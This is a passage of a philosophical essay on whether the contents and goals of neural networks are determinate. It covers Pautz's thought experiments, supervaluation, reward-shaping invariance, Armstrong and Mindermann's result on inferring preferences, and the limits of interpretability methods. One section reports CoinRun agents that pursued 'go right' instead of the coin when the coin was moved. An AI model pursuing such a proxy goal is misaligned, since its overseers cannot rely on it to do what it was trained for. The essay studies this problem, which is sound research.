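Even the conscious Karl's thoughts and desires don't always have a single content. When he quenches his thirst before he has language, it may be indeterminate whether he wants the natural kind water or anything watery. His later thought that democracy is in trouble is also quite indeterminate. So on Pautz's theory, experience narrows the set of interpretations but needn't reduce it to one.

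### Two planets

Pautz's case against Williams's kind of theory uses two imaginary planets. On one, black-and-white earth, every object has a black or white surface and contains a smaller object that nobody can reach. Black objects contain red ones, and white objects contain green ones. A very fast chemical process links the inner and outer colours. Karl, whose species evolved there, is looking at a black object with a red one inside. Pautz asks whether Karl's experience is blackish or reddish.

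Suppose that being conscious of a colour just means having a brain state with the function of tracking it. Karl's brain state tracks the outer black. It also tracks the inner red, and one could regard the black surface as merely a link in the causal chain, like the light or his retina. The physical facts don't seem to favour either description.

The second planet is middle earth, where Harry and Sally meet. Harry's species evolved under a blue sky and has a brain state, B, whose function is to track blue. Sally's species evolved under a yellow sky, and its state B has the function of tracking yellow. Their baby, also called Karl, is born without eyes but with a complete visual cortex. One day he goes into state B and hallucinates a colour. His father's ancestry suggests that the colour is blue, and his mother's suggests that it is yellow.

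Someone who identifies experience with tracking has two options here, and Pautz rejects both. The first is to say that there is no fact about whether the experience is blackish or reddish, or bluish or yellowish. Pautz says this is incoherent, whatever we think about indeterminacy in thought and language. The second is to say that one tracking relation is consciousness and another, almost identical to it, is not. Pautz finds this arbitrary, because being conscious of a colour is very different from not being conscious of it. He concludes that consciousness is something over and above any tracking relation.

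### The same cases without experience

We can replace Karl on black-and-white earth with a robot that has no experiences. We infer the conclusions that follow from Pautz's case, but he does not draw them himself. Suppose one pattern in the robot's network appears for black objects with red interiors, and another appears for white objects with green interiors. The first pattern could represent black surfaces or red interiors, and the second could represent white surfaces or green interiors. Presumably both patterns represent surfaces or both represent interiors, which leaves two interpretations.

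If it is indeterminate whether the robot's states represent inner or outer colour, nothing incoherent follows, because the robot has no experience whose character would also have to be indeterminate. Newton's "mass" is a similar case, in which one word is indeterminate between two quantities. The robot's case is also mild, because inner and outer colours always go together on this planet. The two interpretations therefore agree about whether the robot's states are accurate, unless someone brings in a black object with a green interior.

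Middle earth also leaves two candidates, but these disagree constantly. Suppose engineers combine two networks, one trained under a blue sky and the other under a yellow one, and the result has a pattern with both histories. Under either sky, the pattern is accurate on one reading and inaccurate on the other. A small number of candidates is therefore not reassuring in itself, since two that conflict in ordinary cases are worse than a hundred that nearly always agree.

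Pautz set up his cases to involve two colours, but removing experience from a real system may leave more than two candidates. Between the inner red and the robot's internal state are the chemical process, the light and the image on the camera's sensor, each of which could be a candidate on some theory. Pautz's remarks about Robot Karl point to many interpretations, but he doesn't construct them. Robot Karl therefore gives us a reason to expect a wider set of candidates, but doesn't show that they differ on ordinary cases.

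Whether the set includes the water reading depends on how function limits content. If it does so directly, the water reading is excluded, because water played no part in the robot's successes. But someone might hold that function matters only because it helps give a system reasons, and that only conscious systems have reasons. Function would then exclude no readings in the robot's case. Pautz's theory concerns conscious beings, so it doesn't commit us to this second view. Still, it would be odd if the robot's history of finding rabbits and never water had no bearing on what its states represent.

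Papineau's view leads to a different objection to Pautz, who assumes that an experience and what it represents can't vary independently. If Papineau is right that they can, Karl might have a definitely reddish experience while it is indeterminate whether the experience represents the red interior or the black surface. Karl would then have the same two candidate contents as the robot, so removing experience wouldn't add any candidates.

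### Borrowed content

Theories that base content on experience already have a difficulty with people, who still believe that Paris is in France when they are asleep. As Pautz points out, the experience of thinking could fix only the contents of conscious thoughts, so defenders of these theories need another account of everything else a person believes and wants. Several of them say that unconscious states get their content from conscious ones. Perhaps a network could get its content in the same way.

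Searle's connection principle says that an unconscious state has content only if it could be conscious. Kriegel (2003) reconstructs the argument in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*. Thoughts present their objects in a particular way, so believing that the evening star is beautiful is different from believing that Venus is, although they are the same planet. Searle thinks an unconscious belief is only a state of the brain, and facts about neurons don't settle whether it presents the planet as the evening star or as Venus. Only how it would present the planet if it were conscious could settle that. The belief must therefore be able to become conscious, which Kriegel takes to mean that the laws of psychology allow it.

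A network that has no experiences might still be able to have them. By Searle's principle, if G could become conscious and would then be about rabbits, it is already about rabbits, and if it could not become conscious, it is about nothing. Neither case gives us a set of candidates. To tell which case holds, the engineers would need to know which laws of psychology apply to networks, which nobody knows.

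Kriegel raises a dilemma for Searle about what gives a conscious thought its particular way of presenting its object. If it is some subtle natural relation between the brain and rabbits, an unconscious state might stand in that relation too. If it isn't a natural relation, Searle has to give up naturalism. He may be happy to do so, but anyone who wants to keep naturalism has little reason to accept his principle.

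Pitt (2024) surveys these attempts in *The Quality of Thought* and raises a more general objection. Their defenders want to say that content consists in experience, that experience requires consciousness, and that unconscious states can have content, but these three claims can't all be true. A state that can cause a conscious thought about rabbits need not itself be about rabbits. Nor does a state acquire content because someone can interpret it as having content, just as nobody is in pain merely because we can interpret them that way. This is a strong objection to anyone who identifies content with experience, but it doesn't apply to Pautz's account of belief, in which experience supplies reasons and the best interpretation supplies the content.

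Some of the theories in Pitt's survey couldn't apply to the robot. Terry Horgan and George Graham consider treating a person's conscious states as anchor points and interpreting the unconscious ones to fit them, but the robot has no conscious states. Declan Smithies says that an unconscious belief has the content of the conscious judgement it is disposed to cause, and the robot makes no conscious judgements.

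Kriegel's 2011 theory does cover the robot. On this theory, an unconscious state has a certain content if, in suitable conditions, it would lead some ideal interpreter to judge consciously that the state has that content. The interpreter can be a different creature and doesn't have to exist. Pitt objects that many interpreters are possible, so a state might have infinitely many contents, and some might conflict.

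Having many contents is a problem only if a state must have exactly one. We could treat each ideal interpreter's complete reading of the network as an admissible interpretation and accept only what is true on all of them. Kriegel's definition is more permissive, because it gives a state every content that some ideal interpreter would assign. Both approaches depend heavily on what makes an interpreter ideal. If ideal interpreters must respect causes, functions and evidence, this theory needs the same constraints as the other theories, and conscious interpreters add little beyond a reason to call the resulting content "borrowed".

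### No content and many contents

Pitt thinks that someone who identifies content with experience must either accept unconscious experience or deny unconscious thought. He finds some support for unconscious experience in blindsight. People with damage to part of the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their field of vision, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. But Pitt admits that information could be guiding their guesses without any experience. The robot has no experiences, conscious or unconscious, so accepting unconscious experience wouldn't give its states content.

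The denial of unconscious thought is associated with Galen Strawson, who wrote that meaning exists only in the conscious moment, though he allowed that some unconscious states of experiencing beings have content. He later proposed that these states get their content from the conscious thinking that helped to produce them. Pitt would rather say that unconscious states never have content. He asks why an unconscious state should have content in a conscious being if exactly the same state would have none in a being that was never conscious. On both views, the robot's states have no content, because it has never had an experience. Its conscious engineers set up its training, but this doesn't give its states content on Strawson's view, because he restricts content to the states of experiencing beings.

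To explain how states without content could produce sensible behaviour, Pitt compares them to photographs on a hard drive. The drive contains only patterns, from which a suitable program can produce a picture. A different program could use the same patterns to produce music. A computer can turn a black-and-white photograph into a colour one by changing these patterns, with no colours involved. Similarly, Pitt says, unconscious processes in the brain can lead from one conscious thought to another that follows from it, though nothing in between has any meaning.

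The comparison works less well for the robot. The patterns on the drive encode a photograph because a screen can display it, and on Pitt's view brain states encode thoughts because they can lead to conscious ones. The robot's states lead only to movements. Someone who agrees with Pitt would have to explain the robot's behaviour by the network's physical organisation alone, which is possible in principle.

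Having no content is easy to confuse with having indeterminate content, because G does not determinately represent rabbits in either case. The table compares the three candidate contents for G with the case where G has no content.

| Claim | G has three candidates: rabbits, their parts and their stages | G has no content |
|---|---|---|
| G determinately represents rabbits. | false | false |
| G represents rabbits. | unsettled | false |
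| G represents something. | supertrue | false |
| With a live rabbit in view, G and "nearby" are accurate together. | supertrue | false |
| With only a garden ornament in view, they are inaccurate together. | supertrue | false |

If G has no content, the robot never gets anything right, but it never makes a mistake either.

Supervaluation can't represent this situation with an empty set of admissible interpretations, because every sentence would then be trivially supertrue, including both "G represents rabbits" and "G does not represent rabbits". This is why the definition requires at least one interpretation.

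Adding an interpretation that leaves G blank doesn't help either. The combination of G and "nearby" would be neither true nor false on that interpretation, but admissible interpretations have to be classical. We could fill the gap with every possible truth-value, as van Fraassen did for sentences about Pegasus, but this would only give us some logical truths containing G, without giving G a referent. If G has no content, "G represents nothing" is a settled truth about the network.

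Whether a state has no content or many contents may be partly a matter of terminology. Kriegel imagines a fish that detects a whale and flees. Its brain state carries information, but there need not be a fact about whether the information concerns a whale, undetached whale parts or a stage of a whale's life. The information still explains why the fish flees, since it would flee from any of them. Kriegel considers the view that the state therefore has only informational content and isn't genuinely about anything. He leaves open whether the same is true of people's unconscious states. Pitt similarly concedes that unconscious states may represent in some sense, but not in the way thoughts do.

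Field's account gives us a reason not to infer that a state with indeterminate content isn't genuinely about anything. Newton's "mass" had no single referent, yet he used it to say true things about the Sun and the Earth. The fish's state might likewise partially denote whales, whale parts and whale stages, and be accurate when a whale is near. Reserving the word "content" for states with a single content wouldn't show that other states can't be accurate or inaccurate. To show that the robot's states have no content, one would need the stronger claim that content consists in experience.

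### The interpreter's own words

So far, conscious engineers have listed the candidates, so one could object that the method tacitly relies on people whose thoughts already have determinate contents. Kriegel gives a version of this objection in his account of Colin McGinn's view. Suppose an unconscious state has content only because someone interprets it. If the interpreting state is also unconscious, it needs an interpreter too, and so on. Only a conscious interpretation can end the regress, so no state would have content in a world without consciousness.

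The robot's engineers are conscious, so the series would stop with them. The argument also treats interpretation as something a person does. On Lewis's account, the series never starts, because an interpretation is an assignment of contents, and whether it fits the facts doesn't depend on anyone making it, just as a stone's weight in kilograms doesn't depend on anyone weighing it.

Another version concerns the list itself. The engineers write that G could refer to "rabbits", "undetached rabbit parts" or "rabbit stages". But if Quine is right, their own word "rabbit" is indeterminate in the same way, so it is unclear what their list means. Quine answered that we can ask what a term refers to only relative to a background language. We could ask the same question about the background language, but in practice we stop at our own language and take its words at face value.

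This is still an answer, because the list can use words without determinate referents as long as their possible referents change together. Suppose a mathematician says that "/", the isolated community's symbol, partially denotes i and −i. If we swap the two roots throughout her language, she now lists −i and i, which are the same two numbers. In the rabbit case, if we shuffle the referents of all the engineers' words and change what counts as "partially denoting" to match, their sentence about G remains true, and so do their verdicts about which claims are supertrue and which are unsettled.

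The list would become useless only if we reinterpreted some of the engineers' words but not others. For example, if "rabbit" referred to undetached rabbit parts while "undetached rabbit part" kept its meaning, two of the three candidates would be the same. But then "A rabbit's ear is not a rabbit" would be false, and no competent translator of English would accept that.

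## Estimating how far a network's possible goals diverge

The constraints on interpretation leave the robot several possible goals, such as finding rabbits, reaching collars and scoring points. Whether these form a confined set or a wild one depends on how often they call for different behaviour. This is easier to calculate if we write each goal as a reward function, which gives a number R(s, a, s') to every step a system could take, where s is the state it starts in, a is the action it takes and s' is the state it ends up in.

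A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for every step the system waits for it. An **optimal policy** is one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Representing goals as reward functions leaves out much of what people mean by wanting something. A reward of 1 for reaching a rabbit is the same function as a reward of 1 for reaching an undetached rabbit part, so reward functions don't capture the mildest indeterminacy. They also leave out beliefs, because the standard theory assumes that the system can observe the state it is in. Finding a reward function that fits a system doesn't show that the system has goals, since even a rock follows the optimal policy for a reward function that rewards lying still.

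The reward function we attribute to the robot may also differ from the score its trainers used. The score is part of the training program, and the trained network may pursue something else.

### Different rewards, same ranking

Suppose the robot is at a place called Start, and γ is 0.9. It can go Right for a reward of 1 or Left for a reward of 0, and either move ends the episode. It can also stay at Start for any number of steps, or forever, with a reward of 0 at each step. The total reward is 1 for going Right, 0 for going Left and 0 for staying forever.

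Two changes to a reward function leave the ranking of all policies as it was. One multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The other, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the new reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The reward for each step now includes the discounted potential of the state the robot enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Let Φ(Start) be 2 and every other potential 0.

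- Going Right earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1.
- Going Left earns 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2.
- Staying earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at each step. Over an endless stay, the discounted total is −0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.2 × 10 = −2.

Every total has fallen by 2, so going Right is still best, and the other two options are still equally good. The totals fall by the same amount because, along any path, the potential the robot gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving that state, leaving only the potential of the first state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that shaping lowers the expected total of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. They leave a full description of the changes that preserve the ranking to later work.

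The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode ends. If the place on the left had a potential of 3, going Left would earn 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and would overtake going Right.

Now suppose that the original reward function, the shaped one and a halved one are all admissible.

| Claim | Original | Shaped | Halved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going Right is the best policy. | true | true | true | supertrue |
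| Going Left is exactly as good as staying for ever. | true | true | true | supertrue |
| Going Right brings a positive reward. | true | false | true | unsettled |
| Each step of staying costs nothing. | true | false | true | unsettled |
| Going Right beats going Left by exactly 1. | true | true | false | unsettled |

The goals in this set all make the same actions optimal for the robot and differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. Watching the robot in other environments wouldn't settle these differences, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

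Probably no fact about the network fixes a zero point for its rewards, and for most purposes it doesn't need one. In a conscious creature, the difference between a positive and a negative reward might correspond to the difference between a pleasure and the mildest of several pains, but an unconscious network has neither. The engineers might find a signal in the network that reaches 1 when the robot goes Right, but they would then have to decide whether the signal stands for the reward or for the reward plus 2.

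### What various kinds of data leave open

Engineers often try to infer a reward function from data, usually about people. Skalse and colleagues ask what each kind of data would leave open even if the supply were unlimited. One change that data can fail to reveal is what they call redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's different results but keeps their average. Suppose that searching a hedge turns up a rabbit half the time and a hare the other half. The average reward is 1 if each animal is worth 1, and it is also 1 if a rabbit is worth 101 and a hare −99.

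| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choices of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | potential shaping; redistribution |
| The expected total reward after each action | redistribution |
| The total reward of every complete path from a starting state | shaping with a potential of 0 at the start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
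| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | rewards for impossible steps |
| Perfectly accurate comparisons of any two stretches | positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero; rewards for impossible steps |
| Choices between lotteries over complete paths | positive scaling; shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

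Noisy comparisons reveal more than accurate ones if the judge makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. The frequency of the mistakes then shows how close the options are, whereas an error-free judge's choices show only which is better. To estimate closeness this way, the observer must know the exact form of the noise, and human mistakes rarely follow a simple formula.

The first two rows matter most for the robot, because the engineers mainly have its behaviour as evidence. If they know only that going Right is optimal, the reward for going Left could be 0.99 or −1,000, so "Going Left is exactly as good as staying for ever" is unsettled too. If the robot sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake, the engineers can learn from its errors how the worse options compare. The size of the set therefore depends on both the data and an assumption about how the robot makes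 mistakes.

Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity in data about a reward function is tolerable for a given use if every reward function the data leave open gives the same result. This is the same test as supertruth. They find that most kinds of data meet it for working out an optimal policy in one fixed environment. The exception is accurate comparisons between stretches of behaviour, which are too ambiguous in some environments where actions have uncertain results.

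Suppose the robot moves to a second hedge, where searching turns up a rabbit only 40 per cent of the time. The reward function that gives 1 for either animal still averages 1 per search. The other now averages 0.4 × 101 − 0.6 × 99 = −19. A robot with the first reward function would search the new hedge and a robot with the second would stay away, even though they behaved identically at the old hedge.

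Skalse and colleagues study what happens when a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, even slightly. They prove that, for any average reward we choose, at least one of the reward functions that were equivalent in the old environment gives the action that average reward in the new one. So reward functions that differ only within limits in one environment can differ without limit across several.

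The proof works only if rewards depend on how an action turns out and can be of any size. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, small changes in probability can't shift an average very far. Anyone who finds a reward of −99 for a hare absurd is relying on some such restriction. In any case, the engineers can take the robot to the second hedge and watch what it does, so their uncertainty about hares is ignorance that more data would remove.

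### The coin and the right-hand wall

Researchers have seen two reward functions diverge in this way. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, states formally that "get the coin" and "go to the right" are therefore equivalent reward functions on these levels.

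When the researchers then put the coin in random places, agents went past it to the end of the level. *CoinRun* illustrates one case in which the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Before the test, nobody could have told from watching the agent play which reward function fitted it better. This was ignorance rather than indeterminacy, because the agent's connection strengths already determined what it would do with a coin in the middle of the level, and the researchers could find out by putting one there.

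Changing the training levels is a different kind of remedy. When Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, agents missed it less often, and they did better the more varied the levels were. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. These results are useful to someone who wants an agent that collects coins, but we can't infer anything from them about what the original agent wanted, because training on different levels produces a different agent.

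The test with the moved coin also leaves more than one candidate. The agent might be aiming for the wall, the end of the level or movement to the right, and it would take further levels to tell these apart. Someone could even insist that the agent wanted the coin and believed that coins are always at the right-hand end. Unlike the robot's supposed belief about water behind the hedge, which went against all its evidence, this belief fits everything the agent met in training. It is hard to attribute to an agent with a coin in plain view, but only if we assume that the agent recognises coins by sight. Reward functions alone can't represent this explanation, since they leave out beliefs.

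### Unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its choices in other environments when its beliefs are unknown. They represent the beliefs as a world model, a set of equations for what causes what. For their main results, they also assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that observers know its utility function, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where it learned.

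Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It learned from patients whose blood pressure varied naturally, but now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. They construct two world models that agree on every probability in the original data. In the first, the new patients recover 80 per cent of the time with B and 20 per cent with A, so a system with this model would choose B. In the second, they recover 40 per cent of the time with B and 80 per cent with A, so a system with this model would choose A.

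This is possible because the data show how people with a certain blood pressure fared, but not how everyone else would fare if a drug gave them that blood pressure. The two models fill this gap differently.

The behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Without any data, the system's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anything from −1 to 1, where 1 means that B always works and A never does. The table gives the range under several assumptions.

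| What observers assume | B's advantage in the system's view |
|---|---|
| The system is exactly right about the original patients. | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total. | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute for health that is present in at least 90 per cent of healthy cases. | within −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It pursues a substitute with no known link to health. | −1 to 1 |

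Zero lies inside all four ranges, so none of these assumptions rules out either treatment. The third row resembles the coin agent's situation, in which training favoured a goal that usually went together with the intended one. Bellot and colleagues can give a bound there only because they assume how closely the two goals are linked. Without such a link, the original data don't constrain what the system will choose.

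The range shrinks if the system is also right about a second environment, because fewer world models then fit. Knowing the causal structure can also narrow it, for example if observers know which hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery. The range also depends on how precisely observers can describe the change. If they know only that something about blood pressure has changed, they can't rule out any choice, whatever they saw before.

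The most direct remedy is again to observe the system with the new patients, but for some questions that wouldn't be enough. One is whether the system believes that a patient from one social group would have done equally well had they belonged to another. Bellot and colleagues use this question to test whether the system regards its decision as fair, and they prove that every possible record of its behaviour in the original environment is compatible with the answer yes.

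There may be a fact here that cannot be learned from behaviour, depending on what a world model is. Bellot and colleagues use world models only to represent how the system decides and make no claim about how it actually works. If two such models predict the same choices in every environment, it is hard to see what would make one of them correct rather than the other. If a world model is something inside the network, an engineer could in principle find it there.

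### Unknown rationality

So far we have assumed that the agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p applied to R gives the agent's actual policy.

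Any reward function can fit the policy we observed if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. A more troubling pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If p picks the policy with the highest total reward, −p picks the one with the lowest. The two reversals cancel out, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R).

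In the example with Start, a rational robot goes Right if going Right is worth 1 to it. An anti-rational robot also goes Right if going Right is worth −1 to it and everything else is worth 0, because Right is then its worst option. Potential shaping also gave going Right a reward of −1, but left it the best of the three options. The anti-rational robot's reward function reverses every preference in the rational robot's, so a set that contains both functions is as wild as it could be.

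Collecting more behaviour doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the agent's full policy and so can predict what it will do in every state. They use an earlier result to show how much loss the remaining ambiguity can cause. Suppose someone tries to act on the agent's behalf without assuming anything about the planner. Whatever they do, at least one reward function that fits the agent's behaviour puts their loss at half the worst possible loss or more.

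A scientist with too many hypotheses normally prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. But adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and the same change turns it back. The two pairs are therefore about equally simple. If we also count the time the program takes to run, the result is much the same.

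Choosing the simplest pair can even give the wrong answer. Every pair that fits has to generate the agent's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Pairing the bare policy with a reward of 0 for everything adds hardly any complexity. A sensible description of a person also has to specify their biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they would pay for chocolate or wine. The argument that this makes sensible pairs more complex is informal, and it concerns people. A network that is nearly perfect at a simple task might be an exception, because "maximises R" could be the shortest description of its policy, although the reversed description, "minimises −R", would be about as short.

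These results depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible pair has a very short name. But we would have to know which pair was sensible before we could design the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", assumptions about the planner or the reward that we could not learn by observing the agent. They think people must already share some, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

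We could exclude the reversed pair with a fairly weak assumption, that a system does better by its own goals than it would by acting at random. This also excludes the pair in which nothing has any reward, since no policy is then better than any other. It does not exclude another pair, in which a perfectly rational agent gets a reward for doing whatever it was going to do anyway. Excluding that pair requires an assumption about rewards, for example that they depend on where the system ends up and not on how it moves. Even this wouldn't exclude every reward function constructed to fit the system's behavior.

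The status of the first assumption is less clear for a network than for a person. Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a human being who really does want certain things, so an observer who makes the wrong assumption is wrong about what that person wants. Philosophers who treat rationality as a constraint on interpretation would say that part of wanting something is being fairly effective at getting it. If they are right, the reversed reading of the robot was never a candidate. Otherwise, nothing in the robot's behaviour excludes that reading, and the robot's goal is indeterminate between finding rabbits and avoiding them.

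The two readings are also an example of Field's correlated choices. If we keep the rational planner and reverse only the reward, we get a robot that never goes Right, which doesn't match our robot's behavior. So "If the robot wants to avoid rabbits, it is very bad at it" is supertrue, even on the widest set.

### Looking inside the network

The engineers can examine more than behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether an agent's inner workings could show what it wants. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. She calls his bet, which means that she wanted the money if she judged her chances by the cards and expected to win, or that she wanted to flatter him if she judged them by his manner and expected to lose.

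We could tell which it was from her algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if we know that a certain variable stands for her chance of winning. For a network, finding that out is the same problem as finding out what G stands for.

Researchers test such readings by intervening on the network. They propose an algorithm with an inner variable and a map linking that variable to part of the network's activity. They run the network on one input, replace that part of its activity with what it would have been on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, they count the algorithm as a causal abstraction of the network.

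Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under five assumptions every algorithm for a task passes it on every network that performs the task. The most important other assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can lead to every possible output.

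They also tested this in practice, on language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the answer accordingly. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm perfectly fitted even models whose parameters still had their random starting values and which could not do the task at all. In such a case, the algorithm that the researchers claim to find in the model must come from the map.

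Two restrictions made the results more sensible. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which in their experiments amount to rotating or reflecting the space of activity, the fit was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model and roughly tracked how well the model performed. When they tested a complicated map on names that were not in its training data, the fit was poor. More data can therefore help identify some bad maps. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and other research suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly.

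A sufficiently complicated map can assign a network almost any content, just as a twisted interpretation can assign almost any meaning to the words of a language. Allowing only linear maps resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties and raises the same doubts about what justifies the restriction.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many readings can fit a network even with simple maps. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They searched the network exhaustively and found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings in terms of logic gates. When they instead started from algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry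 them out, they found 159 perfect matches for just two algorithms.

When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Simplicity didn't identify a single best reading here either, and the researchers doubt that we should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than its rival.

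Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four functions. As with the coin, this produces a different network, so it doesn't tell us how to read the first one. The researchers know every connection strength in the first network and can try every input, yet thousands of readings still pass the tests. With little left to measure, only stricter tests could reduce the number, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks are toys, but they also found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

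The number of possible readings is a poor guide to how far a network's goals diverge. The small network computes XOR on every reading, so that claim is supertrue, while many claims about what a particular hidden unit does are unsettled. For someone who asks what the robot's goal is, two readings that differ over whether it is looking for rabbits or collars are a bigger problem than a million that lead to the same behaviour in every situation.

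To avoid counting trivial duplicates, Méloux and colleagues treat two readings as the same if they differ only in swapping 0 and 1. For goals, this detail matters more than the totals. Treating the readings as the same is reasonable for logic gates, but if a pattern in the robot's network stands for how good a destination is, a similar swap makes it stand for how bad the destination is. On that reading, the planner that always picks the highest value always picks the worst destination. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, and the engineers would find the same connections and activity on either reading. The assumption that the robot is fairly good at getting what it wants excludes the reversed pair.

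## Judging when a goal attribution fails

Finding rabbits, reaching collars and scoring points are all admissible as the robot's goal, even if we assume that it is fairly good at getting what it wants. Someone who says that it wants to find a rabbit has picked one of the three, and whether the claim holds depends on how much the three goals have in common.

Under the strict test, "the network wants p" is determinately true only if it is true on every admissible interpretation. A claim can fail this test in two ways. "The robot wants to reach garden ornaments" is false on every admissible interpretation, so the engineers should drop it. "The robot wants to reach a collar" is true on some and false on others, so it is unsettled, and the engineers can look for a weaker claim that is true on all of them.

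### Eight situations

Suppose the robot can end up in only eight situations, each with one object beside it. Candidate A is the goal of finding a rabbit or a hare, B a rabbit or a toy rabbit, and C any of these three. D is the goal of finding water. The table shows which situations satisfy which goals.

| The robot stops beside | A | B | C | Verdict on A to C | D | Verdict on A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
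| 1. a brown rabbit | yes | yes | yes | satisfied | no | unsettled |
| 2. a white rabbit | yes | yes | yes | satisfied | no | unsettled |
| 3. a spotted rabbit | yes | yes | yes | satisfied | no | unsettled |
| 4. a hare | yes | no | yes | unsettled | no | unsettled |
| 5. a toy rabbit | no | yes | yes | unsettled | no | unsettled |
| 6. a puddle | no | no | no | not satisfied | yes | unsettled |
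| 7. a pond | no | no | no | not satisfied | yes | unsettled |
| 8. a water trough | no | no | no | not satisfied | yes | unsettled |

If A, B and C are the only candidates, three situations determinately satisfy the robot's goal, three determinately don't, and two are unsettled. Adding a fourth candidate, D, leaves all eight situations unsettled.

A situation is unsettled if it satisfies at least one candidate but not all of them. These situations are in the union of the candidates' sets but outside their intersection. For A, B and C, the union is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the intersection is {1, 2, 3}, which leaves 4 and 5 unsettled. Adding D expands the union to all eight situations and empties the intersection. A new candidate therefore changes which situations are unsettled only if it enlarges the union or shrinks the intersection.

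Twisted interpretations do neither. If there are infinitely many objects to shuffle, A has infinitely many twisted versions, but situations 1 to 4 satisfy every one of them, so adding them all would change no verdicts. Two candidates are enough to make every verdict indeterminate if situations 1 to 4 satisfy one and situations 5 to 8 satisfy the other.

The share of situations left unsettled is only a rough measure of spread. If we split "beside a hare" into fifty situations, one for each hare in the district, most of the list would be unsettled although nothing about the robot had changed. A more useful measure is how often the disputed cases come up and how much depends on them. A, B and C form a confined set for a robot that works where hares are rare, but on a moor full of hares they leave the robot's most common encounters unsettled.

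The example also shows that "it wants to find a rabbit" can mean either that a rabbit is enough to satisfy the robot or that only a rabbit will do. The claim passes the test on the first meaning, because a rabbit is enough on A, B and C. It is false on the second, because on each of them a hare or a toy would also do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask similar questions about a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the mouse wants cheese with olives, but not cheese on its own, does it want cheese? Suppose the candidate goals are cheese and cheese with olives. Then cheese is determinately necessary, but it is unsettled whether cheese is enough. People who attribute goals rarely say whether they mean that something is necessary or that it is enough, which makes it easy to defend one claim with evidence for the other.

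### Three grades of near-equivalence

Two candidate goals can be nearly equivalent in a stronger or a weaker sense. In the strongest sense, they have the same truth-conditions, so the same possible situations would satisfy both. Finding a rabbit and finding an undetached rabbit part are equivalent in this sense, and so are an ordinary goal and its twisted versions.

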